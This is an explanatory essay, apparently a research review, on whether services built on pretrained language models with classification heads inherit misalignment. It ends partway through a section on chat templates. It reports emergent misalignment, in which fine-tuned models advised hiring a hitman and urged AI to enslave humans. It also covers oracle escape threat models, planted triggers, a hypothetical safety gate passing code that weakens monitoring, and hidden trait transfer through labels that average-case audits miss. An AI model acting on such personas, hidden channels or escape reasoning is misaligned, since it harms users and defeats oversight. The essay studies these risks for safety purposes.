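# Classification heads and restricted outputs: do they limit what a service inherits from its pretrained model?

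## What is a classification head, and what might a model inherit?

A classification head is a small final layer that turns the internal state of a neural network into scores for a fixed set of classes. Companies use these heads when their software needs a decision rather than written text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, lists typical jobs: flagging spam, choosing which of five tools an agent should call, rating the urgency of a support ticket from 1 to 5, and deciding whether a generated reply is safe to display. Roitman estimates that a specialised model takes roughly 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model that writes out its answer takes roughly half a second to five seconds.

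To build one of these services, a developer usually takes a network that another organisation has already trained on a vast amount of text, often a chat model, and replaces or restricts its output. This saves most of the work, but the service may also inherit tendencies that nobody asked for. Researchers have mostly found such tendencies by reading what models write, and a service that can only return "spam" or "not spam" cannot produce that kind of text. Changing the output may have removed the tendencies, or they may remain with fewer ways to appear.

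As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested this directly and published the results. To do so, researchers would train classification heads on a model known to be misaligned and on an otherwise identical model that isn't, then compare the labels. The existing evidence comes from related cases, some much more closely related than others.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector of numbers for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step at layer l as an addition:

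hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each position separately. The vector h at a given layer and position is called the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). No single number in the vector has an agreed meaning. But anything the network has computed about the text that could affect the output at that position must be in the last hidden state, because the final layer receives nothing else. When a service uses a network to turn an input into a vector, the network is the service's encoder.

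A classifier needs one vector for the whole text, and the position it is taken from depends on the type of model. Llama and its relatives are causal, meaning that each position draws only on the text up to that point. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) therefore uses the hidden state of the last token, the only position with access to the full input. An older method comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which describes a Google model that attends in both directions. Its first position can draw on the whole text, so the method puts a special classification token there and uses that token's hidden state.

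### Two ways to read the same vector

The language head is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state gives that token a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A classification head does exactly the same thing with K rows, one per class:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

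Here h is the hidden state of d numbers, W is a K × d matrix of weights, and b adds one constant per class. The service returns the class with the highest probability, or returns the probability itself as a score. If W has a single row and there is no softmax, the head is a scalar head, which returns one number. Most reward models, which grade replies while a chat model is in training, use a scalar head. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, documents the same Llama body in three forms: bare, with a language head, and with a classification head that becomes a regression head when there is only one label.

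Writing a reply takes many readings. The model picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs again. The probability of a reply y₁ … yₙ to an input x is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already written. A slight lean towards a hostile opening can therefore grow, because once the model has written that opening, it is continuing a hostile text. A classification head produces one output, which is not fed back into the model.

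A language head is much larger than a two-class head. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its language head has 128,256 × 4,096 weights, about 525 million. A two-class head on the same hidden state has 2 × 4,096 weights plus 2 constants, or 8,194 parameters, which makes the language head about 64,000 times larger. The Llama figure is not unusual. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) worked with language heads of 514 to 671 million weights in small current models.

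The head's geometry matters more for inheritance. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and Kadav and colleagues use the fact that subtracting the same vector from every row therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, this reduces the head to a threshold and a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is the difference between its two rows. Only the component of the hidden state along that direction affects the label's probability. A language head has 128,256 rows, so its probabilities depend on almost every direction in the space.

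This is probably the best reason to hope that a small head filters out much of what the encoder contains, but it doesn't guarantee it. Training picks the direction that best separates the labelled examples, and an unwanted tendency may well shift the hidden state partly along that direction.

### Four designs

The new head is only one of the things a developer can change. Four designs cover most services.

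| Design | What training changes | What the service can return |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frozen encoder, new head | The head only | A label or score |
| B. Encoder and new head trained together | The head, plus the encoder's weights or small updates to them | A label or score |
| C. Language head kept, answers restricted to labels | Nothing, or the model's weights through examples of correct labels | One of the allowed labels |
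| D. Model fine-tuned to write free text | The model's weights, through examples of written replies | Any text |

Design A leaves the pretrained network untouched. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a small trained classifier takes as input the hidden states from every layer of a frozen language model. An operator can therefore add the classifier to a model already in service and reuse that model's computation. When the head is linear, researchers also call design A linear probing.

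In design B, training also changes the encoder. Devlin and colleagues added only the K × d matrix of new weights for each task, then trained every parameter in the network. Developers with less hardware use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank updates alongside them. Even then, most of the trained parameters are in the encoder. In one of Yousefiramandi and Cooney's runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, training adjusted 12.2 million parameters, of which a linear head for their five patent classes would account for about 15,000.

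*CLSGen* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model trained only to classify had virtually lost the ability to produce usable text after the eleventh pass through the data. A tester can't find out whether such a model still has an unpleasant character by asking it questions. But the loss of usable text doesn't prove that the character has gone, because the hidden states that feed the classifier still carry enough information for it to work.

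Design C is mathematically closer to A and B than its resemblance to a restricted chat model suggests. If each label is a single token, as in *Koa-decision* (2026), a commercial system that outputs its decision as one token, we can keep only the K label rows of the language head and rescale. The result is a softmax over K scores, which is a classification head. However, its rows come from the language head, so the model also uses the direction that separates "safe" from "unsafe" when it writes those words.

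The choice between these designs often depends on access to the model rather than on accuracy. On the five-class patent task, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's best model with a new head reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86, and their best model trained to write the label reached 0.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) could attach classification heads only to open-weight models, because the other models' hidden states were not accessible. A customer who rents a closed model through an ordinary text interface can use only C or D.

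### Bias, persona and goal

"Disposition" is a useful word for any stable tendency to respond in a certain way, whatever its cause. But claims about dispositions vary widely in strength, and evidence for a weak claim does not establish a strong one.

The weakest claim is that a service has inherited a statistical bias, which is a link between some feature of the input and the output that the task does not justify. For example, a spam filter might flag messages in one dialect more often than the same messages in another. To show this, a tester needs a consistent shift in the label between inputs that differ only in that feature. The bias could still come from the labelled examples rather than the pretrained encoder. The tester could attribute it to the encoder if training the same head on the same examples with a different encoder produced a different shift.

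A persona is a character whose traits shape a model's answers across many subjects, so one skewed classifier cannot show that a model has one. The evidence would have to come from several unrelated tasks that share an encoder, such as medical triage, loan screening and content moderation, all leaning in a harmful direction when matched tasks on a control encoder do not. Even then, the leanings might be separate biases that happen to coincide. The case for a persona would be good if weakening one feature in the hidden states shrank all the leanings together, because that would point to a common internal cause. Researchers have found features of roughly this kind in models that generate text, but this does not show whether the features stay active when a model only classifies.

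A latent goal is an aim encoded in a model that could steer its outputs but does not show in ordinary tests. To be evidence of such a goal, the model's errors must depend on their consequences. For example, a safety gate might pass flawed code only when the code would weaken the monitoring of AI systems. Either a latent goal or a crude association between monitoring code and the label "pass" could produce this pattern. To distinguish them, a tester would have to create a case where blocking the code serves the supposed goal, and see whether the label changes. If the model still passes the code, it has a bias or perhaps a planted trigger, which is an input pattern that someone deliberately trained it to react to.

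A single label carries little information, so all of this takes many more trials with a classifier than with a model that writes paragraphs of explanation. This is hardest for goals, because the cases that would reveal them may be rare.

### The insecure-code experiment

The question is urgent because of a finding in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each training reply contained only code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

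The surprising result came when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers dropped the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The original GPT-4o did so 0% of the time, while the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

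Betley and colleagues also trained three models for comparison: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. None showed similar misalignment. The third comparison is the most informative about the cause, because only the code's apparent purpose had changed. The researchers infer that the intent the training examples seem to reveal matters more than their content.

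Betley and colleagues call the harmful behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and contrast it with cases in which a model pursues a definite but wrong objective. So of the three kinds of disposition, a latent goal fits worst. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanation as still contested between a persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent that the data implies, and properties of the training process itself.

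Two further results are relevant to services with narrow outputs. Betley and colleagues repeated the test on a base model, which is trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. It answered everything with code, so they put each question inside a small web-programming task. In that setting, the version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate and the version trained on secure code did not, so starting from a base model is no protection in itself. They also found that asking for answers in JSON or as Python strings, formats closer to the training data, raised the rate of misaligned answers. A rigid format can evidently increase misalignment, although a JSON field, unlike a class label, still has room for a sentence about enslaving humanity.

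*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding in GPT-4o with a larger test of their own, but among 12 open models, only two showed it consistently across repeated runs, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the length of the training replies strongly affected how quickly good examples could undo the damage.

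These are reasons to doubt that every carelessly fine-tuned model becomes misaligned, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss the phenomenon. Betley and colleagues cite work by others in which fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and in which the effect appeared in chat models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters. Anyone who wants to test a classification head therefore needs to check the encoder first, because a small model fine-tuned on insecure code may have no misalignment to pass on.

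The overall misalignment rate is also the wrong measure for judging a classifier built on the model. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, in eight open models and with thirteen training sets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ a great deal in what they did wrong. Some of these behaviours, such as abusive language, need free text, but a loan classifier can discriminate even if it outputs only one bit. A model whose misalignment consists mostly of toxic remarks might therefore make a harmless encoder, while a model with a lower overall rate might make a harmful one.

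The insecure-code experiment used design D, with researchers training on written replies and judging written replies, apart from some multiple-choice measurements on the same kind of model. Suppose a developer fits one of the affected open models with a new two-class head. In design A, all the altered weights stay in place, and the result depends on whether they move the hidden state along the one direction the head uses. In design B, the new training may overwrite the altered weights or leave them alone. Design C instead keeps the language head that produced the misaligned answers, but uses only a few of its rows.

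## What can a model with a fixed output still do wrong?

In the worst case, a developer has unknowingly fitted a two-class head to one of the models that generate text recommending hitmen and calling for AI to enslave humanity. There is a serious argument that the service would still be safe, whatever the encoder contains.

### The argument from narrow outputs

A service that can't write can't insult a user, explain how to make a weapon or persuade an employee to do something. It can't call tools either, because a chat model calls a tool by writing out its name and settings, which a classification head can't do. It also can't reason at length in writing, because its output never goes back in as input. Each answer holds so little information that there is almost no room for a hidden message.

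We can put numbers on the last step. A choice among N possible outputs carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Output | Number of possible outputs | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label from two classes | 2 | 1 bit |
| Label from 28 classes | 28 | about 4.8 bits |
| 16-bit score | 65,536 | 16 bits |
| 500-token reply, Llama-3.1 vocabulary | 128,256⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,500 bits |

The last row is 500 tokens multiplied by log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits per token. All four figures are maximums. Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, so a real reply carries far less than 8,500 bits. A label that rarely changes also carries less than its maximum. If a fraud filter answers "fine" 99% of the time, its answers average 0.08 bits each.

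The point about reasoning holds only if the service takes its label directly from the hidden state. When developers keep the language head (design C), they can let the model write out its reasoning in free text before it gives the label, which is still one bit.

### Oracles with short answers

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety, a point that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) revisits. A sufficiently clever oracle might use its answers to trick people into giving it more control.

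Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed limiting the answers an oracle can give. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would get it released. If such an oracle can say anything, it will choose the output that releases it. A "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list from which the designers have excluded any answer that might lead to escape. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no. For longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

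The design requires that the confinement hold in every respect other than the answers, and that the reward be episodic. An episodic reward means that the oracle acts only to earn the reward for its next answer, not to affect the world many answers later. Otherwise, the oracle could spread a dangerous message over a series of answers that each look harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same problem with two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two can combine into a dangerous message, even though every 5-bit message is safe by itself.

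An ordinary classifier meets some of these conditions fairly well. Its training scores each answer separately, and a frozen classifier without stored history keeps no information between calls. But the guarantee covers less than a lender or a hospital needs. An answer belongs on L if giving it can't lead to the oracle's release, and Armstrong and O'Rourke leave its correctness to the reward. Answering "decline" won't release a loan classifier, but the classifier can still decline the wrong applicants.

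In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the most developed current version of the idea, a system that returns only probabilities that statements are true. Their safety argument rests mainly on how they would train the system rather than on its restricted output. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and the training data mark most human writing as something a person claimed, so that the system treats an expressed goal as evidence to explain rather than a goal to adopt. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and they argue that patterns like this are rare among the networks from which training starts.

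A classifier built on a chat model can return the same kind of number, but this proof doesn't apply to it. Its encoder was trained to imitate human text and then, in most cases, rewarded for replies that evaluators liked. Bengio and colleagues suspect that these two processes create hidden goals. The classifier's answers can also become coordinated much more easily. If an inherited bias moves the hidden state along the direction that the head reads, it can shift thousands of answers the same way without any memory or plan.

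### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) had a similar hope for different reasons. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a limited job such as translation, rather than a single agent with its own goals.

In Drexler's argument, safety comes more from the abilities a system lacks than from the shortness of its answers. If developers optimise a system for a task with limits in space, time and scope, and penalise it for the computation it uses, abilities that don't help with the task are wasteful, and stronger optimisation removes more of them. Drexler compares this to a competitive race car, which can't carry a load of passengers. He adds that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs.

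Neither premise fits a classifier with a pretrained encoder very well. The encoder has already learned from a large share of everything people have written, including villainous characters. In design A, the encoder stays frozen, so training the head does not change what the encoder learned. Training the encoder as well discourages the unwanted material, but only to the extent that it interferes with predicting the labels.

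*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a closely related objection to Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS). It says the report suggested a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, and neglected foundation models, the large pretrained networks that many services now share. Drexler's retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, maintains that the abstract model fits today's reality quite well, although language models turned out very differently from what the report anticipated. Both seem partly right to me. Companies do sell narrow services, but services that look independent may share a network and make related mistakes.

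Drexler is also more cautious in the original report than its central picture suggests. He accepts that combinations of stable components could behave in harmful and unexpected ways, sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and denies that the services model guarantees good behaviour. One control he lists is distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's useful behaviour. The aim is to limit how much information the smaller model holds, which would limit what a service inherits more directly than a new head does.

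### A million loan applications

Limiting the size of each answer doesn't limit which answers a model can get wrong. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n applications into "approve" and "decline", and a one-bit output allows all of them.

Suppose a lender's classifier decides 1,000,000 applications, and a hidden bias affects 1% of the applicants, or 10,000 people, flipping the decision for 20% of them. If those decisions would otherwise have been right, the bias produces 2,000 wrong ones but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

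That is the largest possible drop, and the actual drop will be smaller because some flips will correct mistakes. Suppose the classifier would otherwise be right 90% of the time, both for these applicants and for everyone else, and the flips happen at random. Of the 2,000 flips, 1,800 make a correct decision wrong and the other 200 correct a mistake, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.84%.

A tester who checks 10,000 randomly chosen applications would probably miss this, because the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.3 points, almost twice the drop. The sample includes about 100 of the affected applicants, and the model's error rate on them has risen from 10% to 26%. A tester who looked at those 100 separately would see the problem. But it is hard to know which people to look at, particularly if they share something the lender doesn't record, such as a way of phrasing the application.

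The lender's later records may not help much. If the leaning mostly turns approvals into refusals, nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about a related problem, in which an oracle predicts that a stock will rise and investors make it true by buying. They recommend asking questions whose correct answers stay the same whether or not anyone hears the prediction. Credit decisions don't meet that condition, since a refusal can damage the applicant's finances.

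The 20% is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any small group, whatever the cause. Researchers have measured group differences in real classifiers. A planted trigger would be an extreme case, appearing in a tiny share of inputs and flipping the output for close to 100% of them.

### When the answers add up

The lender's million decisions can carry up to a million bits, about as much as 118 replies at the 8,500-bit ceiling. This is mostly harmless, because a message needs a recipient and nobody at the bank reads the approvals as a code. That reason no longer applies when another model learns from the decisions as training labels.

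*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. One copy, the student, wrote sequences of numbers. The other, the judge, was told that it loved a particular animal. For each prompt, the researchers compared the probability the judge assigned to each of five student sequences under that instruction and under a neutral one. They labelled the sequence whose probability rose most "preferred" and the one whose probability rose least "dispreferred". They then trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs and asked for its favourite animal.

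On 96% of the questions, the student trained with a lion-favouring judge gave "lion" a higher probability than a control model did. For cats the figure was 80%. Swapping the labels reduced these figures to 4% and 2%, which is strong evidence that the labels carried the preference. The preference for pandas did not transfer, with a figure of 44% under the normal labels.

Magistrali and colleagues count one bit per pair. This count is too low, which slightly favors their thesis, because picking the two extremes out of five sequences can convey up to log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits. The effect also largely disappeared in a more realistic version, where the judge chose between two sequences by naming one and only the instruction biased it. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results. So a leaning can get through a very narrow channel, but it doesn't always.

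Numeric scores can do the same. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models using only a judge's scores for the students' own lists of invented words or numbers. Each student learned from about 20,000 scores, over 80 steps of 256 lists each. One experiment used two judges, one instructed that it loved being harsh and the other that it loved being gentle. Neither adjective could appear in the lists, but a Qwen student trained with the first judge came to describe itself as harsher than its twin did after training with the second.

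Across twelve tests of rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the choices implied by the students' answers moved towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point. Six tests showed a statistically clear shift in the students' preferences at the end of training, and two of those shifts were away from the judge's trait. In the main experiments, which used favourite animals, Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Their most useful result for an auditor is that a check of average behaviour would miss the animal preference, because the part of the scores that carried it was so small compared with the part that both judges shared.

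These judges had no classification head and scored text by its probability, and the researchers deliberately gave them their leanings. The experiments therefore don't closely match the loan classifier. They are more relevant to services whose labels are used to select training data or reward another model.

Labels can add up in a simpler way when software acts on them. Roitman's list of typical jobs included choosing which of five tools an agent should call. The classifier in such a system doesn't write the tool call, but it decides which tool is called. Each choice carries at most 2.3 bits, but over 20 choices there are 5²⁰ possible sequences, about 95 trillion. The result of each tool can also become part of the classifier's next input, so the surrounding system can restore the feedback that the head removed.

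A model that outputs only one bit can still cause harm, because the damage depends on the action the output allows, not on the size of the output. For example, if a safety gate labels a destructive command as harmless, the software may run it and delete a customer's database.

### What the scores give away

Many services return a score for every class, which raises the maximum amount of information each call can reveal. With 28 classes and 16 bits per score, that maximum is 448 bits, compared with 4.8 bits if the service returns only the winning label. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much unrequested information such scores can contain. They showed three open vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts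 about the pictures from the models' raw token scores, known as logits.

The two scores for "yes" and "no" revealed very little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given only these two scores identified the object's colour with 14% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. With the 30 to 40 highest scores, accuracy rose to 84%, close to the 85% achieved with the best hidden state. Probes could then also identify properties that the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size. When Fedzechkina and colleagues imitated a commercial interface that shows only the top 20 scores, colour accuracy was between 37% and 48%.

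This supports the argument for narrow outputs only when the output really is narrow, since two scores filtered out nearly everything about the object but a few dozen did not. However, the experiment read scores from a language head, and a new 28-class head might pass on less because its rows serve a different purpose. Leakage is also not the same as bias. The researchers report that the extra attributes did not in practice change the probability of a yes or a no.

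Detailed scores also make a service easier to copy because they show which classes the model treats as similar. *Caliber* (2026) notes that a copier therefore needs far fewer examples than with labels alone. But the same detail helps testers look for inherited leanings. If a leaning lowers an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the label stays the same but the score reveals the shift.

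### Harms removed and harms hidden

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims based on design choices, such as disconnecting a system from the network, from claims based on a model's assumed inability to do something or its habit of refusing. A classification head supports claims based on design. Whatever the encoder contains, the service can't produce abusive text, instructions for an attack or a persuasive lie, and it can't start an action that the surrounding software doesn't offer. A developer can establish this by inspecting the code.

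No such inspection shows that the service treats people fairly, catches the dangerous cases or ranks training data without bias. Those claims depend on which inputs get which labels, and the developer has to measure that. The head makes this harder because it removes the kind of written replies that revealed the problem in the insecure-code models. The lender's classifier words its 2,000 wrong decisions the same way as all the others, so finding them requires comparing groups of applicants, and somebody has to think of the right groups.

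## Is a persona active when the model writes nothing?

A model's persona can distort a classifier's output only if it changes the hidden state that the classification head takes as input. Researchers found these personas in written replies, which could have two explanations. The persona may form only during writing, as each hostile word makes the next more likely, in which case it would not form in a classifier, which writes nothing. Or fine-tuning may shift the hidden states before the reply begins, and this shift then leads to the hostile reply. In that case, the shift could also affect a head at the last input token.

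A transformer processes a token in the same way whether a user typed it or the model produced it. So nothing in the architecture switches a persona off when the output is a label. Only experiments can show how early in the text the persona shift appears.

### Features that act like characters

The best-known evidence for a persona inside the hidden state comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

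h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a gives the strength of that direction in this hidden state. Training favours an accurate reconstruction but lets only a few of the strengths differ from zero. Wang and colleagues used 2.1 million directions and allowed 64 per token. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model while it processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. Because so few directions are available for each token, many of them match something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or legal jargon. Researchers call these directions features.

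The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same conversations, averaged the strength of each feature, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased that average. They then steered with each of the top 1,000, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state at every token, and observed how the replies changed. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. These steering results are much better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than the ranking alone.

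The strongest of the ten features is most active in ordinary web text on quotations from morally dubious characters. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comic-book villain, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. The average increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models' written answers still scored 0% for misalignment. This last result matters more for a classifier than the steering result does, because it shows that the internal shift can exist when the replies look fine.

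These measurements have two weaknesses here. Wang and colleagues averaged the feature's activation over all the tokens of the user's message and any assistant reply, so the averages can't show that the feature was active before the model began writing. The feature also responds to villains in the input. A moderation classifier processes a lot of abusive text, so its encoder would show a strong toxic persona feature even if nobody had misaligned it. A tester would have to compare the feature's activation in the encoder and in its original version on the same text.

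### Before the first word

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took a measurement in the right place. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. For each copy and each layer, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of replies:

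v = average of (mean hidden state over a misaligned reply − mean hidden state over an aligned reply)

They then gave the original and fine-tuned models ten other prompts and recorded the hidden state at the final token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its reply. At layer 23 of 36, fine-tuning had moved this state towards the misalignment direction on all ten prompts in all three models. The shift was small, a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 in cosine similarity (where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated).

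Haseeb and Tahir also traced the shift to particular attention heads, which are parts of the attention update and unrelated to classification heads. They replaced the outputs of the five most important heads with those from the original model. Misaligned replies fell from 51% to 13% in the financial model, from 42% to 11% in the sports model and from 39% to 23% in the medical model. Because the replacement continued while the models were writing, this doesn't prove that the early shift alone causes the misaligned replies, but it suggests that the same components matter both before and during writing.

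Features that fine-tuning weakens provide another clue. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, identifies one that seems to represent the ordinary helpful assistant. It weakened more than any other feature in the misaligned models, and restoring it brought their misalignment scores below 1%. In chat conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which the model processes before writing anything. If a developer wraps each input in the usual chat format and gives the classification head the last token's hidden state, the head may well be reading this position.

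Two further experiments held the text fixed, so the model only had to read it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generate replies under a neutral instruction, then fed each reply back in twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical both times, any difference in the hidden states over its words reflected how the speaker had been described. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay in much the same small set of directions, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

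Nadaf found these directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the later rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. This is strong evidence for one 14-billion-parameter model, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. Either the remaining misalignment reaches the replies some other way, or removing the directions this late is less effective.

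In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to play 275 roles, averaged the hidden states over the replies, and looked for the main ways in which the roles differed. The main axis in each model ran from roles like consultant and reviewer to roles like bard and ghost. For Gemma 2 27B, they also ran the base model on the chat model's replies. The two models' axes were nearly identical, although the base model had written none of the text and nobody had trained it to be an assistant.

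So a network can represent a persona while reading. These two experiments show less about whether that persona is the network's own or that of a speaker in the text. A network needs some representation of a reckless speaker to predict what such a speaker will say next, and a classifier could use it to spot fraudulent financial advice, for example. The representation becomes an inherited disposition only if fine-tuning activates it on inputs that don't call for it. Of the studies so far, Haseeb and Tahir's comes closest to showing this, though it used a small model and only ten prompts.

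### What reaches the last layer

Most classification heads read the last layer, but most of the persona findings come from the middle of the network. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues described a single misalignment direction shared by several fine-tuned models, and found that steering worked best in the central layers. In Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial models, the shift at the end of the prompt was largest at layer 23 and had dropped by more than half at layer 27, so most of it might be gone before it reaches the head. In their sports model, however, the shift barely declined and was largest at the last layer.

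The model's architecture gives a reason to expect a last-layer head to miss some of the persona. The last hidden state at a position must contain whatever affects the next token, but it needn't contain information that affects only later ones. Each layer also stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, which attention makes available to later tokens. A persona present in the middle layers at the end of the prompt can therefore influence the tenth word of a reply through these vectors without ever appearing in the last layer at that position. A classifier doesn't write a reply, so its head receives only the part of the persona that would have shaped the next token.

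That argument is based on the design of transformers, and nobody seems to have measured how large the missing part is. It also doesn't apply to a classifier that takes its input from every layer.

Not every persona-like state in the network affects the output. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play two characters, a deadpan nurse and an anxious novice programmer. While the model wrote as the nurse, they replaced some of its stored keys and values with those from a run as the programmer. Doing this in roughly the first eight layers made the stored values closely resemble the programmer's but had no visible effect on the text. Doing it in layers 9 to 20 gave the nurse much of the programmer's apologetic manner. The experiment was small, with one pair of characters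 and ten short replies per setting, but it suggests that testers who find a persona in some layer of an encoder can't conclude from that alone that it affects the labels.

### Misalignment stored in the chat template

Software usually wraps a user's message in a chat template before passing it to a chat model. The template puts fixed text before the message (markers and usually a default instruction) and a few more markers after it. In June 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that this fixed text explains much of how misalignment spreads. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the questions change from one example to the next while the opening text stays the same. The model can lower its training error by associating the bad behaviour with the opening text, and the behaviour then appears with every other question too.

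Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing small parts of the prompt and scoring the replies for alignment from 0 to 100. A Qwen-2.5-7B model trained on the financial advice averaged 39.7 on general questions. Swapping ten tokens of the opening text for similar ones raised the average to 73.2, while doing the same to the user's question lowered it slightly, to 36.7. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, and it gave misaligned replies even to questions made of random tokens.

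In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values of the opening text with those from the original model and kept everything else from the fine-tuned model. The alignment score rose from 40.8 to 90.4 in the Llama model and from 39.7 to 86.5 in the Qwen model. Replacing the question's stored keys and values instead helped less, and less consistently.

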